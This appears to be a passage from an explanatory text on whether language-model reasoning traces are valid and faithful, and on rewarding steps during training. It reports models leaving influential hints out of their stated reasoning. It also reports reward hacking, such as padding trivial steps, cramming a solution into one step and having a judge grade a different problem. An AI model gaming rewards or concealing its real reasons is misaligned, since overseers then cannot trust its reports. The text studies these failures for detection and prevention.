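The first wrong sentence in a trace may not have caused the wrong answer. Suppose a model's trace for the three-house puzzle begins by misreading a clue as "Ben lives just to the left of Ana", and its answer is "Cy 1, Ben 2, Ana 3". The answer fits the misread clue, but the model may have computed that order before it wrote anything, or it may not have used the sentence when it produced the answer. In either case, correcting the sentence would not change the answer, and the cause of the error would still be unknown.

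### Four combinations

A right or wrong answer can follow either a valid or an invalid trace:

| Answer | Trace | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Valid | "Ana and Ben are neighbours, so Cy is in house 1 or 3. The second clue rules out 3, so Cy is in 1, Ana in 2 and Ben in 3." Answer: Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3 |
| Right | Invalid | "Ben is next to Ana, so Ana is in house 2. Ben is on her right, in house 3, and Cy has house 1." Answer: Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3 |
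| Wrong | Valid | The same trace as in the first row. Answer: Cy 1, Ben 2, Ana 3 |
| Wrong | Invalid | "Ben lives just to the left of Ana. Cy is not in house 3, so Ben and Ana have houses 2 and 3." Answer: Cy 1, Ben 2, Ana 3 |

In the second row, the fact that Ana is next to Ben doesn't prove she is in house 2, because she could also be in house 1. The last two rows end in the same wrong answer, one because of a copying error and the other because of a misread clue.

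Any of these traces could be faithful or unfaithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that even an incorrect trace can be faithful, and that for diagnosis, a faithful record of a mistake is the most useful trace a model can write.

### Right answers after invalid steps

Puduppully and colleagues counted all four combinations for their main arithmetic model, which they trained only on correct traces for problems with up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems of each size. A program accepts a trace if the model defines every quantity before using it, uses the quantities each step requires, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the requested quantity.

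| Operations | Right, valid | Right, invalid | Wrong, valid | Wrong, invalid | Share of right answers with invalid traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,027 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,154 | 256 | 132 | 554 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 1,626 | 750 | 109 | 1,611 | 31.6% |

A second training run gave almost the same share of invalid traces among correct answers at 23 operations. Training twice as long lowered that share only to about 29%.

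Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 366 had a fault visible in the trace itself, such as a symbol the model had never defined. The faults in the other 384 showed only when the program compared the traces with the problem. In one example from the study, the model calculated a quantity as 15 instead of 6. The problem defined a second quantity as 5 more than the first, and a third as nine times the difference between them. That difference is 5 whatever the first quantity is, so the answer was still right.

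The counts depend on what the program checks. It doesn't check how a step combines its quantities, so it accepted a trace in which the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the bones in a lizard, and the number of lizards by the bones in a crocodile. Such mix-ups account for all 20 wrong answers with "valid" traces at 15 operations, and 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. A program that also checked for them would have marked nearly all of these traces invalid.

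The program is also too strict in one respect. If a problem states that two quantities are equal, a person could sensibly use either, but the program accepts only one. In 234 of the 750 traces, using the wrong quantity didn't change the value of the step, and the study doesn't separate sensible substitutions from coincidences. But even if all 234 were sound, 22% of the right answers at 23 operations would still have invalid traces.

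Traces can also give a misleading impression of planning. Tian Ye and others, who created these problems, found that their models calculated only the quantities needed for the answer, and took this as evidence that the models had learned to plan. But the traces they trained on never contained an unneeded step. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which every quantity in the problem was calculated, including unneeded ones. On problems with 15 operations, only 40% of this model's traces had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the main model. Since 38% of the problems had no unneeded quantities, the new model was calculating almost everything it could.

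In training, the question was always about the last quantity in the chain, such as the number of pens in a crate. The researchers then asked about an earlier quantity in the same problem, such as the number of pens in a box, and the main model sometimes kept calculating towards the number in the crate. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers that included unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In a version with more irrelevant facts, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model still usually stopped in the right place, so it had learned something about what a question requires. When it did continue, between 89% and 97% of the extra quantities belonged to the chain for the original question.

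Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured validity, not faithfulness. An invalid trace could be an accurate record of a flawed calculation that happened to reach the right answer.

### Right grids and unintended rules

On ARC tasks, people have to judge whether a rule written in words is the intended one. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to state the rule and produce the output grid for each of 480 test grids from ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-style tasks about concepts such as "inside and outside". They sorted the stated rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

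In one task, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's stated rule was instead to sort the least common colours by the numbers that represent them in the text version and take the second. This rule fits the examples and gave the right grid, but it would fail on a row where the colour with the second-lowest number was not in the middle.

When OpenAI's o3 received the grids as text, it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. For people, the figure was about 7%, or 9% excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw pictures and had no colour numbers to exploit. Given pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. A grid score can therefore overstate or understate how well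 a model has understood a task.

The models gave these rules as part of their answers, after any hidden reasoning, so the rules are not traces. Beger and colleagues treat them as reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning because a model's rule matched its own grid in more than 90% of cases. But a model could also produce a grid in some other way and then state a rule that fits it. When the researchers ran o3 three times on a smaller set, its rule fell into the same category every time for only 54% of the test grids, so a diagnosis based on one stated rule may apply only to that attempt.

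In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked models to write the rule as a Python program, which a computer can test. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right grid on 87.6% of 400 public ARC tasks but a correct program on only 66.8%. Most of the failed programs across the five models tested ran but returned a wrong grid, so code that failed to run explains little of this gap.

The scoring explains more, because a model had to get only one grid right, while its program had to work on the examples, the test grid, about 250 stored grids and 50 new ones. A program that failed on one grid in a thousand would fail this test about a quarter of the time. Another model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly higher on programs (64.5%) than on grids (63.4%), so producing a grid isn't always the easier task.

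*PotARCin* also reports that models frequently contradict their own correct programs. After writing a program that worked on the examples and the test grid, the five models failed 16% of the time when asked to invent a new example of the rule. But every request started a new conversation, so the model could not see its program and may have inferred a different rule. The failures are evidence that models are inconsistent between attempts, but they don't show that a model misdescribed how it reached any one answer.

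*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on ten grids per task and scored only the grids, not any stated rules. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid on 93% of 1,600 new tasks, but all ten on only 23%. Occasional slips would not explain such a large drop, because a model that knew every rule and got one grid in twenty wrong would still solve all ten on about 60% of tasks. One correct grid is therefore weak evidence that a model has the rule, whatever explanation it writes.

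Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. It tended to be similar for tasks that call for the same action, such as recolouring or moving objects, even when their rules differed. They caution that they have not shown that the models use this information to solve the tasks.

### Changing the steps

To test whether a model uses its trace, researchers can change a step and see what happens to the answer. In the three-house puzzle, they could let a model write its trace up to "so Cy is in house 1", change the 1 to a 3, and let it continue. A model that relies on that line should answer "Ana 1, Ben 2, Cy 3". If it still gives the right answer, it may have ignored the line, which would suggest that the trace doesn't show how it reached its answer. But it may instead have reread the second clue and corrected the mistake.

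In 2023, Tamera Lanham and others ran early tests in which they cut short or corrupted a model's trace. According to a summary by Puduppully and colleagues, the answer often stayed the same, though how often depended on the task.

Newer tests vary the intervention. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) uses paraphrases and plausible wrong steps. Paraphrases are a useful control because, if the answer changes when only a step's wording does, that change is little evidence about the effect of the step's content. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cuts traces off at successive points and measures the model's confidence in its answers at each point. After a certain point, the remaining steps have little effect on the final answer, so a mistake in them is unlikely to cause a failure.

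Editing the text may still exaggerate how much a model normally relies on a step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with changes to a model's internal activity. Each problem is a chain of two to six lookups among made-up names, so the model has to find one name before it can look up the next. For each step, they worked out in advance which final answer should follow if that step had a different result.

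Researchers first replaced the name in the text of a reasoning step. In a second test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activity at that name with activity from a run in which the step had the other result. In Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time and the internal change 76.9%. Making the internal change at a random position produced it only 11.3% of the time, so most of the stated steps affected the answer. The text edit may have succeeded more often because a model that continues from edited text can read the new name there, even if it would normally have relied on something else.

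The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its steps as the chains grew longer. The internal change produced the predicted answer 68% of the time with two lookups but 30% with six. The larger model showed no decline. If the same holds for puzzles, a small model's trace would be least informative on the hard problems, where diagnosis is most needed.

These tests included only runs with right answers, which left 224 of 250 runs for the larger model and 120 of 250 for the smaller one. Anyone diagnosing failures needs to know about the excluded runs. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests every trace, whether or not the original answer was right, and includes a harmless edit as a control.

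### Planting a hint

Another kind of test looks for influences that a model leaves out of its trace. Researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's suggested answer. When the model follows the hint, they check whether it mentions doing so. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 study of biased prompts by Miles Turpin and others as evidence that models often give false reasons for their answers. In 2025, Yanda Chen and others found that reasoning models, too, often failed to mention hints that had influenced them.

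In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave misleading hints to 12 open reasoning models and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed one. In 11.8% of these cases, the model didn't mention the hint in either its reasoning or its final answer. The final answers alone were much less informative, since more than half of them didn't mention the hint. In an extreme case from *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers.

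This is a reason to be cautious about rules that models state in their answers, such as those in the ConceptARC study. It also matters to ordinary users because, as Kambhampati and colleagues note, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't show the full traces of their main models.

Hint tests can make traces look less faithful than they are. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can omit the hint and still be faithful by other measures, because the hint may have shaped the reasoning the model wrote down. Such a trace is incomplete, but its steps may still have produced the answer.

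Models also seem to reveal more when using the hint takes work. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with hints they had to decode, sometimes by solving a small deductive puzzle. When not told to hide anything, the models tended to write out the decoding even if they could have done it silently. Puzzle traces may therefore omit less than the simple hint tests suggest, at least when the puzzle takes several steps.

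### Diagnosis without faithfulness

An unfaithful trace could still be useful for diagnosis if its errors predict wrong answers. Two of the studies above contain evidence on this, although neither was designed to test it. The ARC figures in the table are for o3 with grids given as text and come from Beger and colleagues' published percentages.

| What the model wrote | Share of answers that were wrong |
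|---|---|
| Arithmetic, 23 operations: valid trace | 6% |
| Arithmetic, 23 operations: invalid trace | 68% |
| ARC: intended rule | 4% |
| ARC: unintended rule that fits the examples | 45% |
| ARC: rule that does not fit the examples | 65% |

In both studies, an answer was much more likely to be wrong when the model's trace contained errors. The arithmetic result was almost the same at 20 operations, where 4% of answers after valid traces were wrong, compared with 68% after invalid ones. Difficulty may explain some of this link, because a hard problem can cause mistakes in both the trace and the answer even if the answer doesn't depend on the trace. The arithmetic comparison partly controls for difficulty because it compares problems with the same number of operations.

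Whether a trace's validity predicts a correct answer also depends on training. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid one, so checking their traces could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer can raise accuracy without making traces more valid.

A trace is more useful for predicting a wrong answer than for explaining it. At 23 operations, 94% of the wrong answers came with an invalid trace, so checking the trace behind a wrong answer would nearly always turn up a mistake. But about a third of all invalid traces led to right answers, so that mistake could easily be harmless.

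A more direct test would be to correct the first wrong step in a failed attempt, let the model continue, and see whether it now gets the answer right. Paraphrasing the wrong step in other runs would show how often the model recovers just because it gets another try. But the correction must not give away the solution. In the three-house puzzle, supplying "Cy is in house 1" would solve most of the puzzle for the model. Changing "Ben lives just to the left of Ana" to "just to the right" would only restore a clue the model already had, so a correct answer after that change would be much better evidence that the misreading caused the failure.

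## Can checks on single steps be used to train the model?

A program or judge that can find a wrong step in a finished trace can also score steps during training. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each attempt can depend on the answer, on the steps or on both. If it depends only on the answer, the traces can get worse as the answers get better. Rewarding steps can prevent this, but only if the model can't learn to write bad steps that the checker accepts.

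### Two ways to score an attempt

The simplest versions of the two rewards are:

answer reward = 1 if the whole answer is right, 0 if not

step reward = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T) / T

Here T is the number of steps, and each c is 1 if that step is valid and 0 if it isn't. Researchers call training with the first kind of reward outcome supervision and training with the second process supervision. Three attempts at the three-house puzzle show how they differ:

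| Attempt | Answer reward | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: the four steps of the reference trace, with the right answer | 1 | 4/4 |
| B: "Cy is not in house 3, so Cy is in house 1. That leaves Ana in 2 and Ben in 3." | 1 | 1/2 |
| C: the first three reference steps, then "Ana is in house 3 and Ben is in house 2" | 0 | 3/4 |

A common training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same puzzle. It makes an attempt more probable if its reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. With answer rewards, the average is 0.67, so training encourages A and B equally and discourages all of C, including its three sound steps. With step rewards, the average is 0.75, so training encourages A, discourages B, and neither encourages nor discourages C.

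A step reward can't fully replace the answer reward. A model that writes "Cy is not in house 2" and stops would get a perfect step score because its only step is valid, even though it hasn't solved the puzzle.

### The first comparisons

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on school arithmetic, using a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers had people look for wrong steps in solutions that ended in the right answer.

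| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then answer rewards | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Imitation, with a judge trained on step labels choosing from 96 attempts | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models got about the same number of answers right, but the one trained to imitate people made fewer mistakes in its steps. Adding answer rewards after imitation barely changed the step errors. These error rates are rough because the people checking the steps often disagreed. Counting only the mistakes that both raters found would lower the 3.5% rate to 0.5%, and counting those that either found would raise it to 6.5%.

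The step labels mattered less than they appear to in the table. A judge trained only on whether the final answers were right did almost as well, with 14.8% wrong answers and 4.4% with a wrong step. Its scores agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be specific to their dataset.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) moved to harder competition mathematics and collected far more human labels, covering 800,000 steps. They found that a judge trained on these labels was much better than one trained on answers. With its help, their system solved 78% of a sample of problems. However, they used the judge only to choose between finished solutions. The model that wrote the solutions received no reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show what happens when a model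 trains against such a judge.

Later work has mostly tried to avoid the cost of human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several alternatives, including formal proof checkers and a method that has a model continue from a step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. In the three-house puzzle, continuations from "Ana is in house 1" would all fail unless the model retracted that step. But continuations from "Ana is in house 2" would mostly succeed even if the step was a guess, so this method can reward an unjustified step.

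### What answer rewards do to traces

Valmeekam and colleagues measured how answer rewards affect traces in their maze study, where a program can check every line of a trace. They used reinforcement learning to further train the two models that had been trained on correct A* traces, giving each one 10,000 new mazes of the type it was first trained on. The table shows results on that same type. The last column is the product of the two before it.

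| Model and stage | Mazes solved | Correct paths with a valid trace | Mazes with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-wall, before | 56.2% | 81.1% | 45.6% |
| Random-wall, halfway | 82.4% | 65.3% | 53.8% |
| Random-wall, end | 89.1% | 43.4% | 38.7% |
| Wilson, before | 79.9% | 97.1% | 77.6% |
| Wilson, halfway | 88.9% | 97.9% | 87.0% |
| Wilson, end | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88.0% |

In the first half of its training, the random-wall model solved many more mazes, and the number it solved with a valid trace also rose. In the second half, its accuracy rose another 7 points, but the share of all mazes that it solved with a valid trace fell by 15 points. The model had therefore stopped searching properly on some mazes where it used to, because sloppy solutions to mazes it had previously failed would not have lowered that share.

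The type of mistake changed too. Across all five maze types, the share of this model's responses with malformed lines fell from 31% to 22%. But the share whose first mistake was closing a cell that was not on the open list, which A* does not allow, rose from 18% to 40%.

Answer rewards don't always cause this drift, since the Wilson model's traces stayed almost perfectly valid. The mazes may explain the difference. A Wilson maze has no loops, so only one route leads to the goal, and a model that takes its path from a faulty search will usually get the path wrong. In a random-wall maze, the model may still find a correct path after a faulty search, because there can be many routes and any of them counts. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

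Earlier training also seems to matter. The researchers gave the same training to models that had learned from mixtures of correct and swapped traces. Validity on Wilson mazes rose from 84.9% to 91.9% for the model with a quarter of its traces swapped, but fell from 30.3% to 13.2% for the model with three quarters swapped, while the latter's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 91.2%. Rewarding right answers strengthens whatever method already produces them, and the second model mostly produced them by ignoring the trace. Traces that start out valid may therefore not stay valid, so a developer would need to keep checking them during training.

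### Rewarding steps that are both valid and new

*Rewarding Novel Deductions* adds step rewards for logic puzzles. The model first translates the clues into formal constraints, such as "Ana + 1 == Ben" for Ben living immediately to the right of Ana. It then writes its steps in pairs, each with an ordinary sentence and a formal statement of the same deduction, and finally gives its answer. A solver program called Z3 tests every formal statement:

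1. The statement is valid if it must be true given the clues and the general rules, such as one person to a house.
2. It is trivial if the general rules alone make it true.
3. A valid, non-trivial statement is new if it doesn't repeat a clue and doesn't already follow from the general rules and the earlier steps.
4. It is contradictory if it can't be true together with the clues, the rules and the earlier steps.

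The third test leaves the clues out because every valid statement follows from them, so nothing would ever count as new. Applied to a wordy solution of the three-house puzzle, the tests give these results:

| Statement, in order | Valid? | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben live in different houses | Yes | No, the general rules require it |
| Cy is not in house 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Cy is in house 1 | Yes | Yes |
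| Cy is not in house 2 | Yes | No, it repeats an earlier step |
| Cy is not in house 3 | Yes | No, it repeats a clue |
| Ana is in house 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Ben is in house 3 | Yes | No, it is the only house left |

All seven statements are valid, so a reward for validity alone would give this trace full marks, though only three statements make progress. The model could earn the same score by copying the second clue seven times. Copying is also safer than reasoning, because a real deduction might be wrong. A model that made one mistake in four steps could raise its score from 75% to 95% by adding 16 copies of a clue.

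The full reward combines the solver's tests with the answer:

reward = base + (0.5 + 0.5 × accuracy) × process

base = 0.15 × parsed + 0.10 × format + 0.60 × accuracy

process = 0.40 × novelty + 0.30 × consistency − 0.15 × contradictions

The model earns the "parsed" reward for output that the software can read and the "format" reward for output that follows the required layout. "Consistency" means that the steps and the final answer can all be true together. If the model's version of the clues contradicts itself, the model receives only the base reward.

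If every term runs from 0 to 1, a well-formed attempt with the right answer earns between 0.70 and 1.55, and one with a wrong answer earns at most 0.60. A model therefore can't earn more by writing good steps towards a wrong answer than by getting the answer right.

The researchers trained four models on 250 ZebraLogic puzzles and tested them on 700 others. The answer-only column below shows the better of two versions, one with ordinary reasoning and one with the paired format.

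| Model | Before training | Answer-only reward | Full reward without novelty | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.9% | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 24.0% | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 18.7% | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

Models trained with the full reward scored 6 to 15 points higher than those trained with the answer-only reward, and results varied by only about a point between runs. They also scored 8 to 16 points higher on Knights and Knaves and 5 to 11 points higher on law-school admission puzzles. This is good evidence that step rewards can improve puzzle solving, at least when a solver can check the steps.

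Most of the benefit depended on rewarding novelty. Without that reward, three of the four models did worse on ZebraLogic than with answer-only rewards. Failed attempts by Qwen3-4B-Thinking also grew from an average of 9 steps to 49, with many more contradictions. The researchers suggest that a model penalized for contradictions learns what to avoid but gets too little guidance on what to do. The argument that a model rewarded for validity alone could just restate known facts is sound, but they didn't train such a model to test it.

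The largest puzzles remained hard. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 92% of the small puzzles but only 20% of the extra-large ones, and it solved just one of the 33 puzzles with six houses and six attributes.

The reward also misses unjustified steps that happen to be true, although it catches false statements and repetition. In a puzzle with one solution, every true statement about that solution follows from the clues, so "Ana is in house 2" counts as valid and new even as an opening guess. Attempt B in the first table would get credit for "Cy is in house 1" too, because the solver tests the formal statement and ignores the bad reason given for it.

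The solver also cannot detect a misread clue, because it relies on the model's own translation of the clues. If the model puts Ben immediately to the left of Ana instead of to the right, the constraints still have exactly one solution, "Cy 1, Ben 2, Ana 3", and every step towards it can be valid, new and consistent. Only the accuracy term reflects the mistake, and the attempt could still earn the full 0.60 available for a wrong answer.

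### Rewarding plans that help

A step can be valid and new without helping whoever has to finish the puzzle. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, reward the plan written by one model, the planner, according to whether it helps a second model, the executor. The executor reads the problem and the plan and writes the final program or answer. Training changes only the planner.

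The reward has two equal parts:

reward = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

"Success" is whether the executor's result passes the tests. "Quality" is a score from 0 to 1 given by a judge model. To train this judge, the researchers collected 6,000 problems with good reasoning and added small errors to copies of that reasoning, such as a dropped case or an arithmetic mistake. "Uplift" is the executor's success rate with the plan minus its success rate without one, each estimated from three tries.

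Suppose the executor solves a problem in one of three tries by itself and in every try with the plan. The uplift is 0.67, and with a quality score of 0.9 the reward is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.8. If the executor always solves the problem without the plan, the uplift is zero and even high-quality reasoning adds nothing to the reward. If the plan makes the executor worse, the second term is negative.

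Han and colleagues tested this on programming and mathematics, not on puzzles. The figures are averages over four tests of each kind.

| Model | Programming: success reward only | Programming: full reward | Mathematics: success reward only | Mathematics: full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.3% | 54.9% | 64.7% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.5% | 34.5% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 72.3% |

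The gains are consistent but mostly small, and they depend on the settings. With five tries instead of three to estimate uplift, Qwen2.5-7B's programming score was 53.2%, only 0.9 points above its score with the success-only reward. Plans averaged 136 tokens with the full reward and 166 with the success-only reward, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the improvement.

When the researchers removed uplift and added the judge's quality score directly to the success reward, the programming score fell to 51.6%, slightly below the score without a judge. The difference is only about nine problems out of 1,228, but the result doesn't support the idea that rewarding reasoning that looks good is enough.

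Uplift tests whether the text changes what happens next, which the solver in *Rewarding Novel Deductions* doesn't. But a plan can be useful without being a good explanation. For the three-house puzzle, the most helpful plan possible would be "Cy 1, Ana 2, Ben 3", which just states the answer. The programming judge was trained to mark down plans that give away the finished code, and a puzzle version would need a similar rule.

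### Compared with imitating reference traces

Neither study compared its rewards with training on reference traces, so it's unclear which would work better on the same puzzles. Rewards and reference traces correct different mistakes, though, and require different resources.

| Training signal | What it can correct | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference traces | Ignorance of a method the model would not find by itself | Mistakes that never appear in the traces | Writing and checking the traces |
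| Solver-checked steps | False, contradictory or repeated statements in the model's own attempts | Misread clues, and bad reasons for true statements | Many attempts, and a formal version of the puzzle |
| Usefulness to an executor | Plans that are vague, misleading or irrelevant | Errors that don't affect the executor | Many attempts, a trained judge and repeated executor runs |

The two approaches can also work together. Imitation can provide the first successes that training with rewards requires, as it did with Song and colleagues' tower puzzles, and rewards then let the model learn from its own mistakes. Training on failed branches, as in the 4×4 Sudoku experiment, can also let the model learn from its mistakes, but it still requires a way to detect the failures.

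Solver-checked rewards require only modest computing power for a small model. One pass through the training puzzles took Qwen3-4B-Thinking about 45 minutes on four high-end processors, and the researchers allowed up to 25 passes, or about 19 hours. Writing the puzzle rules in a form that a program can check can be harder. Logic grids and Knights and Knaves translate easily into formulas, and Waugh suggests that the move checks in Pencil Puzzle Bench could be used to build step rewards. Such checks can't assess the steps of most puzzlehunts or sentences that state an ARC rule, so a model has to judge them.

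### When the judge is another model

A model judge can supply the rewards for training. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each step of a mathematical solution 16 times and took a majority vote. They trained a judge on these votes, without using any correct answers, and used its verdicts to train a seven-billion-parameter model. That model averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, compared with 43.9% for one rewarded for matching the correct answers.

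This reward used only the judge's overall verdict on each solution, and Rahman and colleagues found that even this needed strict format rules. Without them, the model added an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The judge graded that problem instead and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero. Allowing only one answer, with nothing after it, prevented this.

Rewarding individual steps as well led to two more tricks:

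- With a reward for the share of correct steps, the model split simple operations into many tiny ones. This is the same trick as padding a logic puzzle with copies of a clue.
- With another formula, which divided the reward by the number of steps, the model put the whole solution into a single step. One correct step out of one is a perfect score.

With penalties to control the number of steps, models trained with the researchers' best step-based reward averaged 44.0% on three of the tests, compared with 41.1% for those trained on the overall verdict. Two of those tests have only 30 questions each, so the gap amounts to about three questions.

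Similar problems occur outside mathematics. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), an agent could run the same test again and again to satisfy a judge that looked for repeated attempts to fix a program. The researchers added programmed checks that only subtract points for such behaviour, so the agent can't earn a reward from them. A puzzle trainer could penalise repeated clues in the same way, even where no program can judge the rest of the trace.

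The stepwise score from PuzzleWorld would be especially easy to exploit as a reward. It depends only on the last matched step, so a model could skip the reasoning, list many guesses about how the puzzle ends, and get nearly full marks if the judge accepted one. Comparing the step score with the answer score during training can expose such cheating. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to repeat identical criticisms of a text, and its step reward kept rising while its reward for correct final judgements fell.
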